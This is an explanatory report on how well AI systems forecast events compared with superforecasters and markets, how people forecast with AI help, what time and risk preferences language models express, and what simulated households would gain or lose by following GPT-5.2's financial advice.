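Alur and colleagues compared their system with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records in forecasting tournaments. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the system had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.1076, against 0.1110 for the superforecasters' median forecast and 0.1451 for the general public's. The difference between the system and the superforecasters was not statistically significant. On a harder set of 1,610 questions from a prediction market, where traders bet on events, the system scored 0.1258 and the market price scored 0.1106. Combining the system's forecasts with the market price gave a better score than either alone.

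Most of these questions were about events that had already happened, which makes it hard to keep the answers out of the system's search results. A search for "Google stock price analysis" can return an article that reveals a price the system is supposed to predict, even when the researchers have asked only for older articles. The researchers estimated that about 1.65 percent of search results leaked information in this way. They also ran a small live test on open markets, where leaks were impossible, and the system was competitive with the market there too.

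ForecastBench scores AI systems on events that have not yet happened when they submit their forecasts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters. Cassi's system was in the lead, and its results and those of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Seventeen submissions were ahead of the superforecasters on an early ranking based on questions about data series, such as share prices. Cassi's system also ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, which often require judgement about one-off events.

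The comparison is weakest on the human side, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses them to estimate how superforecasters would do on newer questions. It acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable over time, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems which keep improving are being compared with human forecasts from a single point in time. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

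Another problem, raised in a pseudonymous forum post by Dominus (2026), is that entrants see the market price when they answer a market question. Of the 527 entrants ForecastBench had tested by August, none had demonstrably beaten that price, and neither had the superforecasters. This doesn't refute the claim of parity, but it means that a good score on those questions may depend heavily on the traders' knowledge. The homeowner can't draw on that knowledge, because there is no betting market on her house.

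In FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots, which cannot see their answers. Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots and compares the result with the professionals' combined forecast. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

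| Tournament | Bot team's average score per question | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap between the professionals and the bots. If the two teams were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5 percent of the time. This does not prove that they are equally skilled. In the spring tournament, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a modest lead for either team. Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64 percent of the spring questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin.

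Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots did not help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in a separate Metaculus competition open to anyone. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but he calls these results closer to an exhibition than a strict contest.

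The homeowner is more likely to ask an ordinary chatbot than a specialised system. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models are about six months behind the specialists and will match the best humans by the end of the year. A team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, so most people now have no forecast at all. An AI forecast could be a large improvement for them even if it were slightly worse than the team's.

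Most decisions also require conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if someone takes a certain action. The homeowner needs to know how likely flood damage is with and without the barrier. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

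Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead her. Houses with barriers may flood more often than houses without them, because people who live near rivers buy barriers. She needs a causal forecast, which compares the same house with and without a barrier. Such a forecast is hard to score because only one of the two futures happens. The institute is trying to avoid this problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and watch what follows.

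Researchers can also check causal forecasts against experiments. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) compared AI forecasts with 3,068 measured effects from 39 economics papers and concluded that the forecasts could usefully inform policy and research. Decision-makers often have no trial to consult, and Vivalt points out that AI then only has to do better than human guesses. An AI estimate of a savings programme's effects is therefore worth having, though a trial would be better.

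### Whether people forecast better with AI

An accurate AI helps only if its user forecasts better with it than she would alone. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested this in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) with 991 people recruited online, who answered six questions about future events and could consult an AI assistant as much as they liked. Each participant received $5 and could earn up to $100 more for accurate forecasts.

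*AI-Augmented Predictions* compared three groups. The first had an assistant instructed to follow superforecasters' methods, such as breaking a problem into smaller ones and looking for errors in its own reasoning. The second had an assistant instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. Both assistants ran on GPT-4 Turbo. The control group used DaVinci-003, an older, weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. The trial tested much weaker AI than is available now.

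The superforecasting assistant and the overconfident one improved accuracy by similar amounts, between 24 and 28 percent compared with the control group. One of the six questions produced extreme results, and when the researchers left it out, the gain was 41 percent with the superforecasting assistant and 29 percent with the overconfident one. This ranking is fragile because it depends on excluding one question, and the researchers did this analysis after seeing the data.

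The trial does not show why even the overconfident assistant's bad advice helped. The assistant may have supplied useful facts, or its users may have ignored its certainty and used the rest of its advice. Having any specific number to start from may also have been better than having none. The trial also does not measure how AI compares with having no assistant, because everyone in the control group had a weak chatbot. Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent evidence that people with the same assistant converged on similar answers and made the crowd's combined forecast worse.

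*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), a newer and much smaller study, found less benefit. Ming recruited 78 people in Berkeley, California, and put them into 26 teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and fourteen had access to one of four language models. Team members discussed questions from the prediction market Polymarket, but each person gave their own forecast. Ming multiplied the Brier scores by 100, so answering 50 percent every time would score 25.

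People without AI scored 14.7. The four models, working alone, averaged 5.5, and the market scored 3.5. Ming sorted the people with AI into three groups according to how they had used it:

| How people used the AI | Number of people | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Took over its answer with little added reasoning | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used it to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 3.8 |

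The people who used AI to check their guesses were less accurate than people with no AI, and less accurate than if they had answered 50 percent to every question. Those who reasoned back and forth with it were nearly as accurate as the market.

Ming attributes the difference to people's own skills. Among those with AI, people who were better at seeing things from another person's perspective made more accurate forecasts (r = −0.32, p = 0.04), but people with higher general cognitive ability did not. Without AI, both traits predicted accuracy. Ming argues that this is because the model gives everyone a minimum level of analysis, and people then differ in how well they question it.

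This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Ming sorted people into the three groups after watching how they worked. People who reason well may question an AI more and also forecast better, even if the questioning doesn't improve their forecasts. Two of the groups had only nine members each, and teammates' forecasts were not independent. Ming describes the study as a pilot and is preparing a larger one.

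Sorting people into groups does not affect the comparison between everyone with AI and everyone without it. Weighted by group size, the people with AI averaged about 13.6, barely better than the 14.7 averaged by people without it and far worse than the models alone. Most people with AI would have done better by copying the model's number. If that result holds up in larger trials, the accuracy of AI forecasters will be a poor guide to the accuracy of their users.

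Ming also tested a "Socratic" model, which asked questions and withheld answers, on a separate group of 30 people. About 30 percent of them reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21 percent in the main study. But people who would otherwise have copied an answer could not, and they scored an average of 14.9, about the same as people without AI. Users disliked the model and rated it 1 or 2 out of 10. A designer who wants people to think for themselves may have to accept that some will forecast worse and many will stop using the tool.

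Both studies scored probabilities without requiring anyone to act on them. De Neufville argues that a probability is hard to use on its own, because someone making a decision also needs to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it. The homeowner would learn more from hearing that the risk falls from 8 percent to 3 percent if the council repairs the embankment, and she could then ring the council before buying anything.

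### Rare events and distant years

After ten years, the homeowner will know whether her house flooded, but she will have learned little about whether her adviser's estimate was right. If the true risk was 8 percent, there was a 92 percent chance of no flood. If no flood came, a forecaster who had said 2 percent would get a better Brier score than one who had correctly said 8 percent.

An insurer can do better by pooling cases. Among 1,000 similar houses on different rivers, a risk of 8 percent means about 80 floods and a risk of 2 percent means about 20, so the insurer would soon notice if its estimate was wrong. Developers can also train and test AI forecasters on such records. But no comparable set of separate cases exists for nuclear wars or severe pandemics, which are among the unlikely but serious harms that a prudent society has to consider.

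Long-run forecasts are hard to score even when the events are common. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, an older review by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found little useful evidence in past forecasts of ten years or more. Many were too vague to judge. For example, a 1964 forecast predicted a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991, but whether it came true depends on how many users count as wide access. Others gave no level of confidence, or had no simple comparison forecast to show how difficult the question was.

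Most questions in the research that made superforecasters famous covered one to six months, so that research does not fill this gap. An earlier project by the psychologist Philip Tetlock included questions about events up to 25 years away, but when he published his results in 2005, few of the forecasts for ten years or more had come due. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are also mostly those with the shortest time spans.

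Researchers who want to test AI's long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcomes cannot easily use past events instead. A fair test of a 20-year forecast would need a model with no information from the past 20 years, and Alur and colleagues had trouble excluding even a few months of information.

Brier scores barely separate forecasters who disagree about a rare event, though a small disagreement about one month can become a large one over decades. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1 percent chance each month, and another gives it 0.1 percent. If these chances stay constant and independent, the first forecast implies a 91 percent chance of the disaster within 20 years, and the second implies 21 percent. Yet if the first forecaster is right, her expected Brier score on the monthly questions is better by only about 0.00008. That is roughly a fortieth of the gap between Bridgewater's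 system and the superforecasters, which was too small to be significant.

Some forecasting habits that produce good scores over months could be harmful over decades. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time". This is sound advice for a question about next month, but over 30 years the times when the world changes quickly may matter most.

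Forecasts of AI progress give some idea of how well forecasters do when change is fast. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had done better. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, that year. AI went on to solve one. A single surprise would prove little, since events with a 5 percent chance should happen one time in twenty, but Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

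The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* shows how slowly evidence about forecasters' accuracy accumulates. In 2022, the institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, it could score 38 near-term questions, on which the two groups had done about equally well. The tournament was mainly about the long-term questions, and these scores give no reason to trust one group over the other on those.

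Long-run forecasts can still be useful. If the homeowner's adviser can only say that her risk is between 6 and 30 percent, she should still buy the barrier. If the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 15 percent, the average is 8 percent, and she should buy it on that evidence too. But learning which figure is right before deciding would be worth up to 4,000 to her, because she could skip the barrier if the risk turned out to be 1 percent. If her adviser told her only "8 percent", she would have no reason to pay 1,000 for a survey of the embankment.

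## The time and risk preferences that AI models express

An adviser needs more than a correct estimate of the homeowner's flood risk, 8 percent, to tell her whether to buy the barrier. She would pay 10,000 now to prevent a loss that may be years away and will probably never happen. The adviser has to weigh later losses against present costs and decide how much safety is worth. If she doesn't tell an AI adviser how to do this, its answer will reflect a default it acquired in training.

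Economists infer people's preferences from their choices, and researchers now do the same with language models. They measure expressed preferences, which are the trade-offs implied by a model's choices or advice, whether or not the model has preferences of its own. In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) argue that models do not want anything, but that training on human text and human feedback leaves them with tendencies similar to preferences.

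### Money now or more money later

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure patience. Each of its 27 questions offers a choice between a sum of money today and a larger sum later. The answers yield an estimate of k, the steepness of hyperbolic discounting, and a higher k means less patience. Claude, Gemini and Alibaba's small model Qwen3-8B all scored 0.0016 per day. People in an earlier study scored 0.013, about eight times as much. The questionnaire can produce only a limited set of values, so the three identical scores do not show that the models are equally patient.

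The researchers then tested two Qwen models another way. For each question, they varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate sum, until the model switched its choice. The table shows the median k from this search beside the questionnaire scores, and what 100 dollars in 180 days would be worth today at each k.

| Who answered, and how | k per day | Value today of 100 dollars in 180 days |
|---|---|---|
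| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B, questionnaire | 0.0016 | 78 |
| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | 0.0025 | 69 |
| People, questionnaire | 0.013 | 30 |
| Qwen3-4B, switching point | 0.018 | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B, switching point | 0.057 | 9 |

Both Qwen models looked more patient than people on the questionnaire but less patient than people on the switching-point search. The search result for Qwen3-8B is especially weak, because the search found a switching point for that model on only eight of the 27 questions.

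Asking these models to reason first did not make their choices sensible. Qwen3-4B chose $31 today over $620 in a week. It had mentioned inflation when answering the same question with a lower offer. When researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer as a heroin patient, it chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had immediately, saying that waiting might help with impulse control.

Larger models do better on at least one test of consistency. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between 20,000 dollars in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, so that only the 20,000 dollars could arrive in time. A newer version of Qwen3-4B chose the larger sum anyway about half the time, mostly because it took whichever option came first. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time, so the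 erratic answers of small models are poor evidence about the models that most people consult.

### Whether newer models are more patient

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, compared 16 models released between 2024 and late 2025. They asked each model to choose for a user between 100 dollars now and a larger sum after one month, six months, a year or five years, and to give its reasoning. They repeated each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time, and found the annual interest rate that best fitted the choices. A lower rate means more patience.

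| Developer | Older model | Intermediate model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 11.4% | Claude 4 Sonnet: 6.9% | Claude 4.5 Sonnet: 6.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 6.7% | GPT-4.1: 4.1% | GPT-5: 4.9% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 7.4% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 5.4% | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 11.3% |

Newer models were mostly more patient and more consistent, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview was about as impatient as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was especially impatient over one month. Fish and colleagues suggest this may be because it factored in the trouble of arranging a delayed payment.

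Differences of this size can change a recommendation. Suppose the homeowner's flood, if it comes, will come in five years, and her average loss is 16,000. At GPT-5's rate of 4.9 percent, that loss is worth about 12,600 today, so the barrier is worth buying at 10,000. At Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate of 11.3 percent, the loss is worth about 9,400, so the barrier is not worth buying.

A low discount rate may be weaker evidence of patience than it seems. If a savings account pays 4 percent, anyone with money in one should take 105 dollars in a year over 100 now, because she can draw on her savings in the meantime. A model that chooses the 105 may just be making a sound financial calculation. Cohen and colleagues raised the same problem with experiments on people.

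The rates are also hard to reconcile with the questionnaire scores. Both studies make AI models look patient, but to very different degrees. A model with a k of 0.0016 would want $158 in a year to give up $100 today, while most of the models that Fish and colleagues tested would have accepted $108 or less.

Earlier work by Ali Goli and Amandeep Singh, first circulated in 2023 and published in 2024, found instead that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less patient than people. GPT-3.5 always took the earlier reward, no matter how much larger the later one was. Better models probably explain part of the change, since Fish and colleagues gave old and new models the same prompt and the newer ones were mostly more patient. Prompts may explain another part, since Fish and colleagues always asked for reasoning, and Goli and Singh found that asking GPT models to explain their choices brought them closer to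 people. The test method also matters, because changing it was enough to move both Qwen models from one side of the human score to the other. Nobody has run all of these tests on both the old and new models, so it is impossible to tell how much of the reversal comes from the models themselves.

Cook and colleagues measured patience less directly, through a simulated job search. A job seeker receives wage offers one at a time and must accept each or keep looking. Holding out for a better wage means giving up income now for more later, so the job seeker's decisions imply a discount factor, the share of a reward's value that remains after a delay of one period. They tested open models, most of them fairly small, that researchers can run on their own hardware. They report that discounting was stable under tightly controlled prompts. But they conclude that preferences were more fragile in the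 job search than in simple games about dividing money, and that fewer of the choices fitted any consistent set of preferences.

That is not surprising, because a job seeker who takes a low offer may be impatient or may have misjudged her chances of a better one. A model may also reproduce the standard solution from economics textbooks. Cook and colleagues found signs of textbook knowledge in the models' written reasoning but did not try to separate its effect from that of preferences.

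### How a model's scores can work as utilities

Researchers have studied risk preferences more exactly. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary around that average. The models had to answer with only A or B.

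Before a language model produces its next token (a word or part of a word), it computes a score for every token it knows. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over all tokens. The setting τ, called temperature, controls how random the choice is. If A scores 2, B scores 1 and every other token scores far lower, the model will answer A about 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 88 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.5.

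Economists have used the same formula for human choices since the 1970s. In the random utility model, a person's utility from option i on a given occasion is

Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ

where uᵢ is the steady part of her utility and εᵢ is a random disturbance. She picks the option with the highest total. If the disturbances follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, her chance of picking each option is exactly the probability in the first formula. A model's scores can therefore stand in for the steady part of utility. Economists have to infer that part from people's choices, but anyone with access to a model's internal workings can read it directly.

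The match is purely mathematical, so it would hold even for a model whose scores were nonsense. Buchanan and Foster therefore had to test whether the scores behaved like utilities. They assumed that a portfolio's value takes the form

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in percent and σ is the standard deviation. A positive β means risk aversion. They compared the scores of A and B across hundreds of pairs of portfolios and estimated how much an extra point of return raised a score and how much extra risk lowered it. The ratio of the two gives β. For models whose scores are hidden, such as GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they asked each question 20 times and worked from how often the model chose each letter.

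### Risk aversion in twelve models

All twelve models were risk-averse. The estimates of β ran from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral. According to the formula, a portfolio with an expected return of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent is equivalent to a sure return of 6.7 percent for Qwen3-8B and 2.8 percent for Ministral. A saver choosing between that portfolio and a safe account paying 3 percent would therefore be advised to pick the safe account if they asked Ministral and the portfolio if they asked Qwen.

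When one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk than another, every model gave it the higher probability. The models also rarely contradicted themselves by ranking A above B, B above C and C above A.

The models did worse when something irrelevant changed. If both portfolios are identical, a model should choose each letter half the time, but several models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Google's Gemma 4, chose the same letter almost every time. Adding a third portfolio worse than both others should not affect the choice between those two, but it shifted the odds in all twelve models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had the smallest average shift, equivalent to a change of about 17 percent in the odds, and Gemma 4 had the largest, equivalent to roughly a fifteenfold change.

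Buchanan and Foster removed the effect of position from their estimates by asking every question in both orders, which a user who asks only once can't do. In the seven models whose scores they could read, position never decided the choice when one portfolio was plainly better. It decided 14 percent of choices that traded a higher return against higher risk, and 42 percent of choices between portfolios of equal estimated utility. A user with a different attitude to risk could care a great deal which of two portfolios she gets, even when the model rates them almost equally.

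The layout of the question mattered too. When the prompt listed the portfolios' figures compactly instead of in sentences, the estimate of β for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which is close to indifference to risk. That drop is much larger than the difference between any two models in the main test.

This change is smaller than it sounds, because Llama's preferences were weak under both layouts. Suppose it has to choose between a safer portfolio (return 5 percent, standard deviation 10) and a riskier one (return 12 percent, standard deviation 35). The estimates imply that it would choose the safer one 54 percent of the time with sentences and 47 percent of the time with the compact list. Gemma 4 had far stronger preferences, and its β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across three versions of the prompt.

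Most of these results come from answers models gave without reasoning first. When Buchanan and Foster had four small models explain themselves before choosing, estimated risk aversion rose in two and fell in two, and the bias towards one position became stronger in all four. They did not repeat this test on the larger commercial models.

### Better beliefs with more human preferences

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that a model can be good at probabilities and still handle risk inconsistently. They gave twelve models 16 questions from experiments on human biases. Ten tested beliefs, for example by checking whether the model accounted for base rates. Six tested preferences, including one from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

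Suppose someone receives $1,000 and must then choose between another $500 for certain and a coin toss for another $1,000 or nothing. Most people take the certain $500. Now suppose she receives $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and a coin toss to lose $1,000 or nothing. Most people toss the coin. Yet both choices are between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Under expected utility theory, she can prefer either option, but her preference shouldn't change with the wording.

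Larger and more advanced models gave more rational answers to the questions about beliefs and more human-like answers to the questions about preferences. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten belief questions, and its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did so on all ten. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, and Claude 3 Opus did so on four.

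Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more like people's, while more data and computing power improve their statistical reasoning, but they tested neither explanation. The models they studied date from about 2023 and 2024, so the trend may not have continued. If it has, an AI adviser could estimate the homeowner's flood risk correctly and still change its recommendation when she describes the same choice as a loss instead of a gain.

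### Installing a chosen preference

Developers can replace a model's default attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster did this with Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower task. They picked a target value of β and calculated, for each pair of portfolios, how far apart the scores of A and B should be for an investor with that attitude. Training then brought the gaps between the model's actual scores closer to those targets. It also penalised the model for favouring one position or reacting to an irrelevant third portfolio.

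They made two versions and tested them on new pairs of portfolios. The version with a target of 0.0001 came out at 0.000087, and the one with a target of 0.0045 came out at 0.00456. The paper states that both targets fall within the 95 percent confidence intervals, but its standard errors put them slightly outside. The differences are too small to matter to an investor. When the two portfolios were identical, both versions split their choices almost evenly.

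Suppose a client can choose between a portfolio that returns 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10 and one that returns 12 percent with a standard deviation of 45. The version with the lower β would favour the risky portfolio, and the other would favour the safe one. Both target values of β were below the model's original 0.0091, so the experiment showed that fine-tuning can make a model bolder but did not test whether it can make one more cautious. Training took less than an hour for one version and about two and a half hours for the other.

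A cruder method shifts a model's patience while it is running. Rios-Sialer and colleagues identified a pattern in the internal activity of a small Qwen model that distinguished long-term answers from short-term ones, then added that pattern to the model's activity as it worked. At the best setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. Adding the pattern more strongly made the writing worse.

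Prompt instructions, like the future-oriented ones that Mazyaki and colleagues used, are even easier to use, but their effects vary. In experiments by Bini and colleagues, telling a model to think like a rational investor made its answers only modestly more rational. Cook and colleagues found that models usually divided money about equally, but kept more for themselves when the prompt presented the same decision as a currency exchange.

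A bank could therefore give its advice model whatever risk preference suited the bank, and customers could not easily find out. The same technique could fit a model to a client's own attitude to risk, if someone had measured it well.

### From test answers to advice

Economists normally treat choices as evidence of a preference only if they are consistent enough for a single utility function to explain them. Some models come close to that standard on some tasks. Gemma 4's attitude to risk hardly changed with the wording of the prompt, and GPT-5's choices over time fitted a single interest rate almost perfectly. But Llama 3.1 8B's attitude to risk barely persisted when the layout changed. People are inconsistent too, as the coin-toss questions show, so perfect consistency would be too strict a test. It makes sense to call a tendency an expressed preference if it appears across different wordings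 and orders, and to treat anything less stable as noise.

If a user knows that a model is consistently too cautious for her, she can correct for it, but she can't correct for an answer that depends on which option she mentioned first. She could, however, ask again with the options reversed and the facts described differently, and disregard the recommendation if it changes.

Stable test answers still may not predict the advice a user gets. To test whether their measure of patience was robust, Fish and colleagues added 36 different user names to the prompt. The names had almost no effect on the results of six models. But a name is a small change compared with what a real user might mention, such as her credit card debt, her children or her fear of losing her job. A good adviser should respond to all of these.

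Fish and colleagues do not establish whether a model's implied interest rate carries over to other settings. They trust their tests more for ranking models than for exact numbers. Their best evidence of wider relevance comes from another test, in which models assigned tasks to workers and had to balance a company's revenue against equal pay. Developers whose models favoured equal pay also tended to have models that Americans rated as leaning further towards the Democratic Party. This is encouraging for the method, but the comparison covers only four developers and does not measure patience.

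A model's default preferences matter less when users state what they want. Fish and colleagues also gave 15 of the models an interest rate to use on the user's behalf, and each model made the right choice at least 94 percent of the time. But few people could state their own discount rate, and even fewer would think to include it in a question about a pension. Researchers can test models in conditions closer to ordinary advice by giving them a household's full finances and working out how much patience their recommended savings imply.

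## What following AI advice would do to household saving and investment

In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues had ordinary people write to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about their money, then simulated what would happen to someone who followed its advice every year from age 22 to 89. In the simulation, nearly everyone built up savings and owned shares. But people also cut their spending sharply when they lost a job, even if they had enough saved to avoid doing so.

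### How the simulation works

The researchers recruited 1,000 American adults online and kept the answers of 952. Each person wrote three short messages to an AI adviser: a description of their finances, a question about how much to spend over the coming year, and a question about how to invest. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only a third mentioned a dollar amount.

The other half of the method is a life cycle model, which economists use to simulate how people earn, save and spend over their adult lives. It follows 1,000 simulated people who start at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and live to 90 at most. They may lose a job or get a raise. They can hold cash and bonds, diversified share funds, individual shares, and other risky assets such as gold and cryptocurrency, but they cannot borrow.

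In the paper's main example, a simulated 26-year-old worker earns $68,810 before tax and $62,223 after tax, and has $24,380 in savings. The program randomly picks a set of messages written by someone of similar age, income and employment status. Here the writer was a 25-year-old who had saved about $80,000, struggled "to justify spending" and wanted to go out more. The program replaces the writer's age, income and savings with the simulated worker's and keeps every other detail, including the $1,700 monthly rent.

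In at most 200 words, GPT-5.2 recommends keeping three to six months of essential expenses in cash, investing 15 to 25 percent of income, and moving $300 to $600 a month into a separate account for fun. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turns this advice into amounts for the year: $44,378 for spending, $12,445 for diversified share funds and $5,400 for cash and bonds. The simulation then draws the year's shocks at random. This worker keeps their job, gets a raise and begins the next year with $43,310 in savings. The program picks a new set of messages, and GPT-5.2 has no memory of its earlier advice.

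GPT-5 Mini seems to have made a mistake here. The $5,400 for cash and bonds is twelve payments of $450, the midpoint of the range GPT-5.2 suggested for the fun account. If that is where the figure came from, GPT-5 Mini counted money for going out as savings, and the worker saved 29 percent of take-home pay instead of 20. Such mistakes probably do not explain the main results, because the researchers got very similar lifetime patterns when they had GPT-5.2 specify the amounts itself.

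The advice also varies by chance. When the researchers ran the same messages through the whole process five times, the standard deviation for a typical person was $3,220 for recommended yearly spending and 6.5 percentage points for the recommended share of savings in equities.

### What the advice would improve

More than a fifth of the survey respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, and a third owned no shares. In the simulation, virtually everyone has more than $10,000 by age 30, and almost everyone owns shares, mostly through diversified funds. About half of the simulated people hold some gold, cryptocurrency or similar assets by retirement, but these make up only 2 to 3 percent of their wealth on average. Shares average about 65 percent of simulated savings, compared with 30 percent among the respondents, and this proportion falls after age 45. A similar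 decline is optimal in standard theory because older workers have fewer years of wages ahead of them.

These gains take years to build up. If respondents followed the advice on their own messages just once, the share who own equities would rise by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

GPT-5.2's answers often cover a risk that the user has left out. Liquidity, or having money within easy reach, comes up in 84 percent of its answers but only 6 percent of people's messages. Its advice also changes with the worries people do mention. When a message refers to inflation or a recession, recommended saving rises by about 4 percent of income and the equity share falls by 2 percentage points, which is consistent with theories of precautionary saving. When a message mentions financial hardship, recommended saving falls by about 10 percent of income.

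The simulation does not measure advice about debt well. "Debt" is one of the most common words in people's messages, but the simulated people cannot borrow, and GPT-5 Mini counts loan repayments as spending. The best advice for someone with credit card debt at 20 percent interest may be to pay it off, but the simulation would miss the benefit.

### Why this is excess caution

Choukhmane and colleagues also worked out how patient a person would have to be to save as much as GPT-5.2 recommends. In their model, a person's lifetime utility is

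U = u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + β²u(c₂) + …

where c is consumption in each year and β is the discount factor. (The full model also allows for the chance of dying.) β is normally below 1, but the advice from GPT-5.2 implied a β of 1.034, which means giving the future more weight the further away it is. Over 40 years, 1.034 compounds to about 3.8, so a 26-year-old would care almost four times as much about enjoying a meal at 66 as about enjoying the same meal now.

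Two other models gave similar results, with a β of 1.054 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.032 for the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. No one could have predicted these results from laboratory measures of model patience, in which GPT-5 discounted future money at an ordinary 4.9 percent a year.

The high β does not prove that GPT-5.2 puts extra weight on the future. As the researchers point out, it may recommend saving a lot because people usually save less than their advisers suggest. If so, the advice would suit people who only partly follow it but harm those who follow it fully. Wanting to leave money to heirs could also justify high saving, but few people mentioned this.

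GPT-5.2's advice is most clearly too cautious after a job loss. The simulated people's income falls by about half, and GPT-5.2 recommends cutting spending by a similar proportion, even though they have sizable savings they can access. Under the life cycle model's best plan, they would draw on those savings and barely cut their spending.

The same advice implies a risk aversion of 5.3, which is moderate on a scale where log utility is 1. It means that an extra dollar is worth about 39 times as much (2^5.3) to someone whose spending has just halved. Building a buffer is prudent because the money will be worth so much more in a bad year. But someone who follows GPT-5.2 gives up spending for years to build that buffer, then leaves most of it untouched when the bad year comes.

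The advice for retirement has the same fault. More than 98 percent of the recommended withdrawals are at or below 4 percent of savings, a common rule of thumb among financial advisers. Almost nobody following the life cycle model's best plan would withdraw so little. Suppose a woman retires at 65 with $1 million, earns 2 percent a year after inflation and withdraws 4 percent of what remains at the start of each year. She withdraws $40,000 in the first year but only about $24,000 at age 89, and at 90 she still has $591,000. She could have spent about $50,000 every year instead. A real retiree might want to keep some money for care bills or a longer life, but the 4 percent rule doesn't justify keeping this much.

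Round numbers are also common in the saving advice, where 31 percent of recommended rates are multiples of 10 percent. Rounding does little harm unless the rule stays the same when a person's circumstances change.

GPT-5.2 is less cautious about investments, where it recommends more shares than people hold now. It usually advises people on where to put new savings but gives little advice on rebalancing what they already own, so they end up taking the most risk after share prices have risen. For example, if a saver has $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds, and share prices rise by half, shares will make up 69 percent of her portfolio, up from 60 percent.

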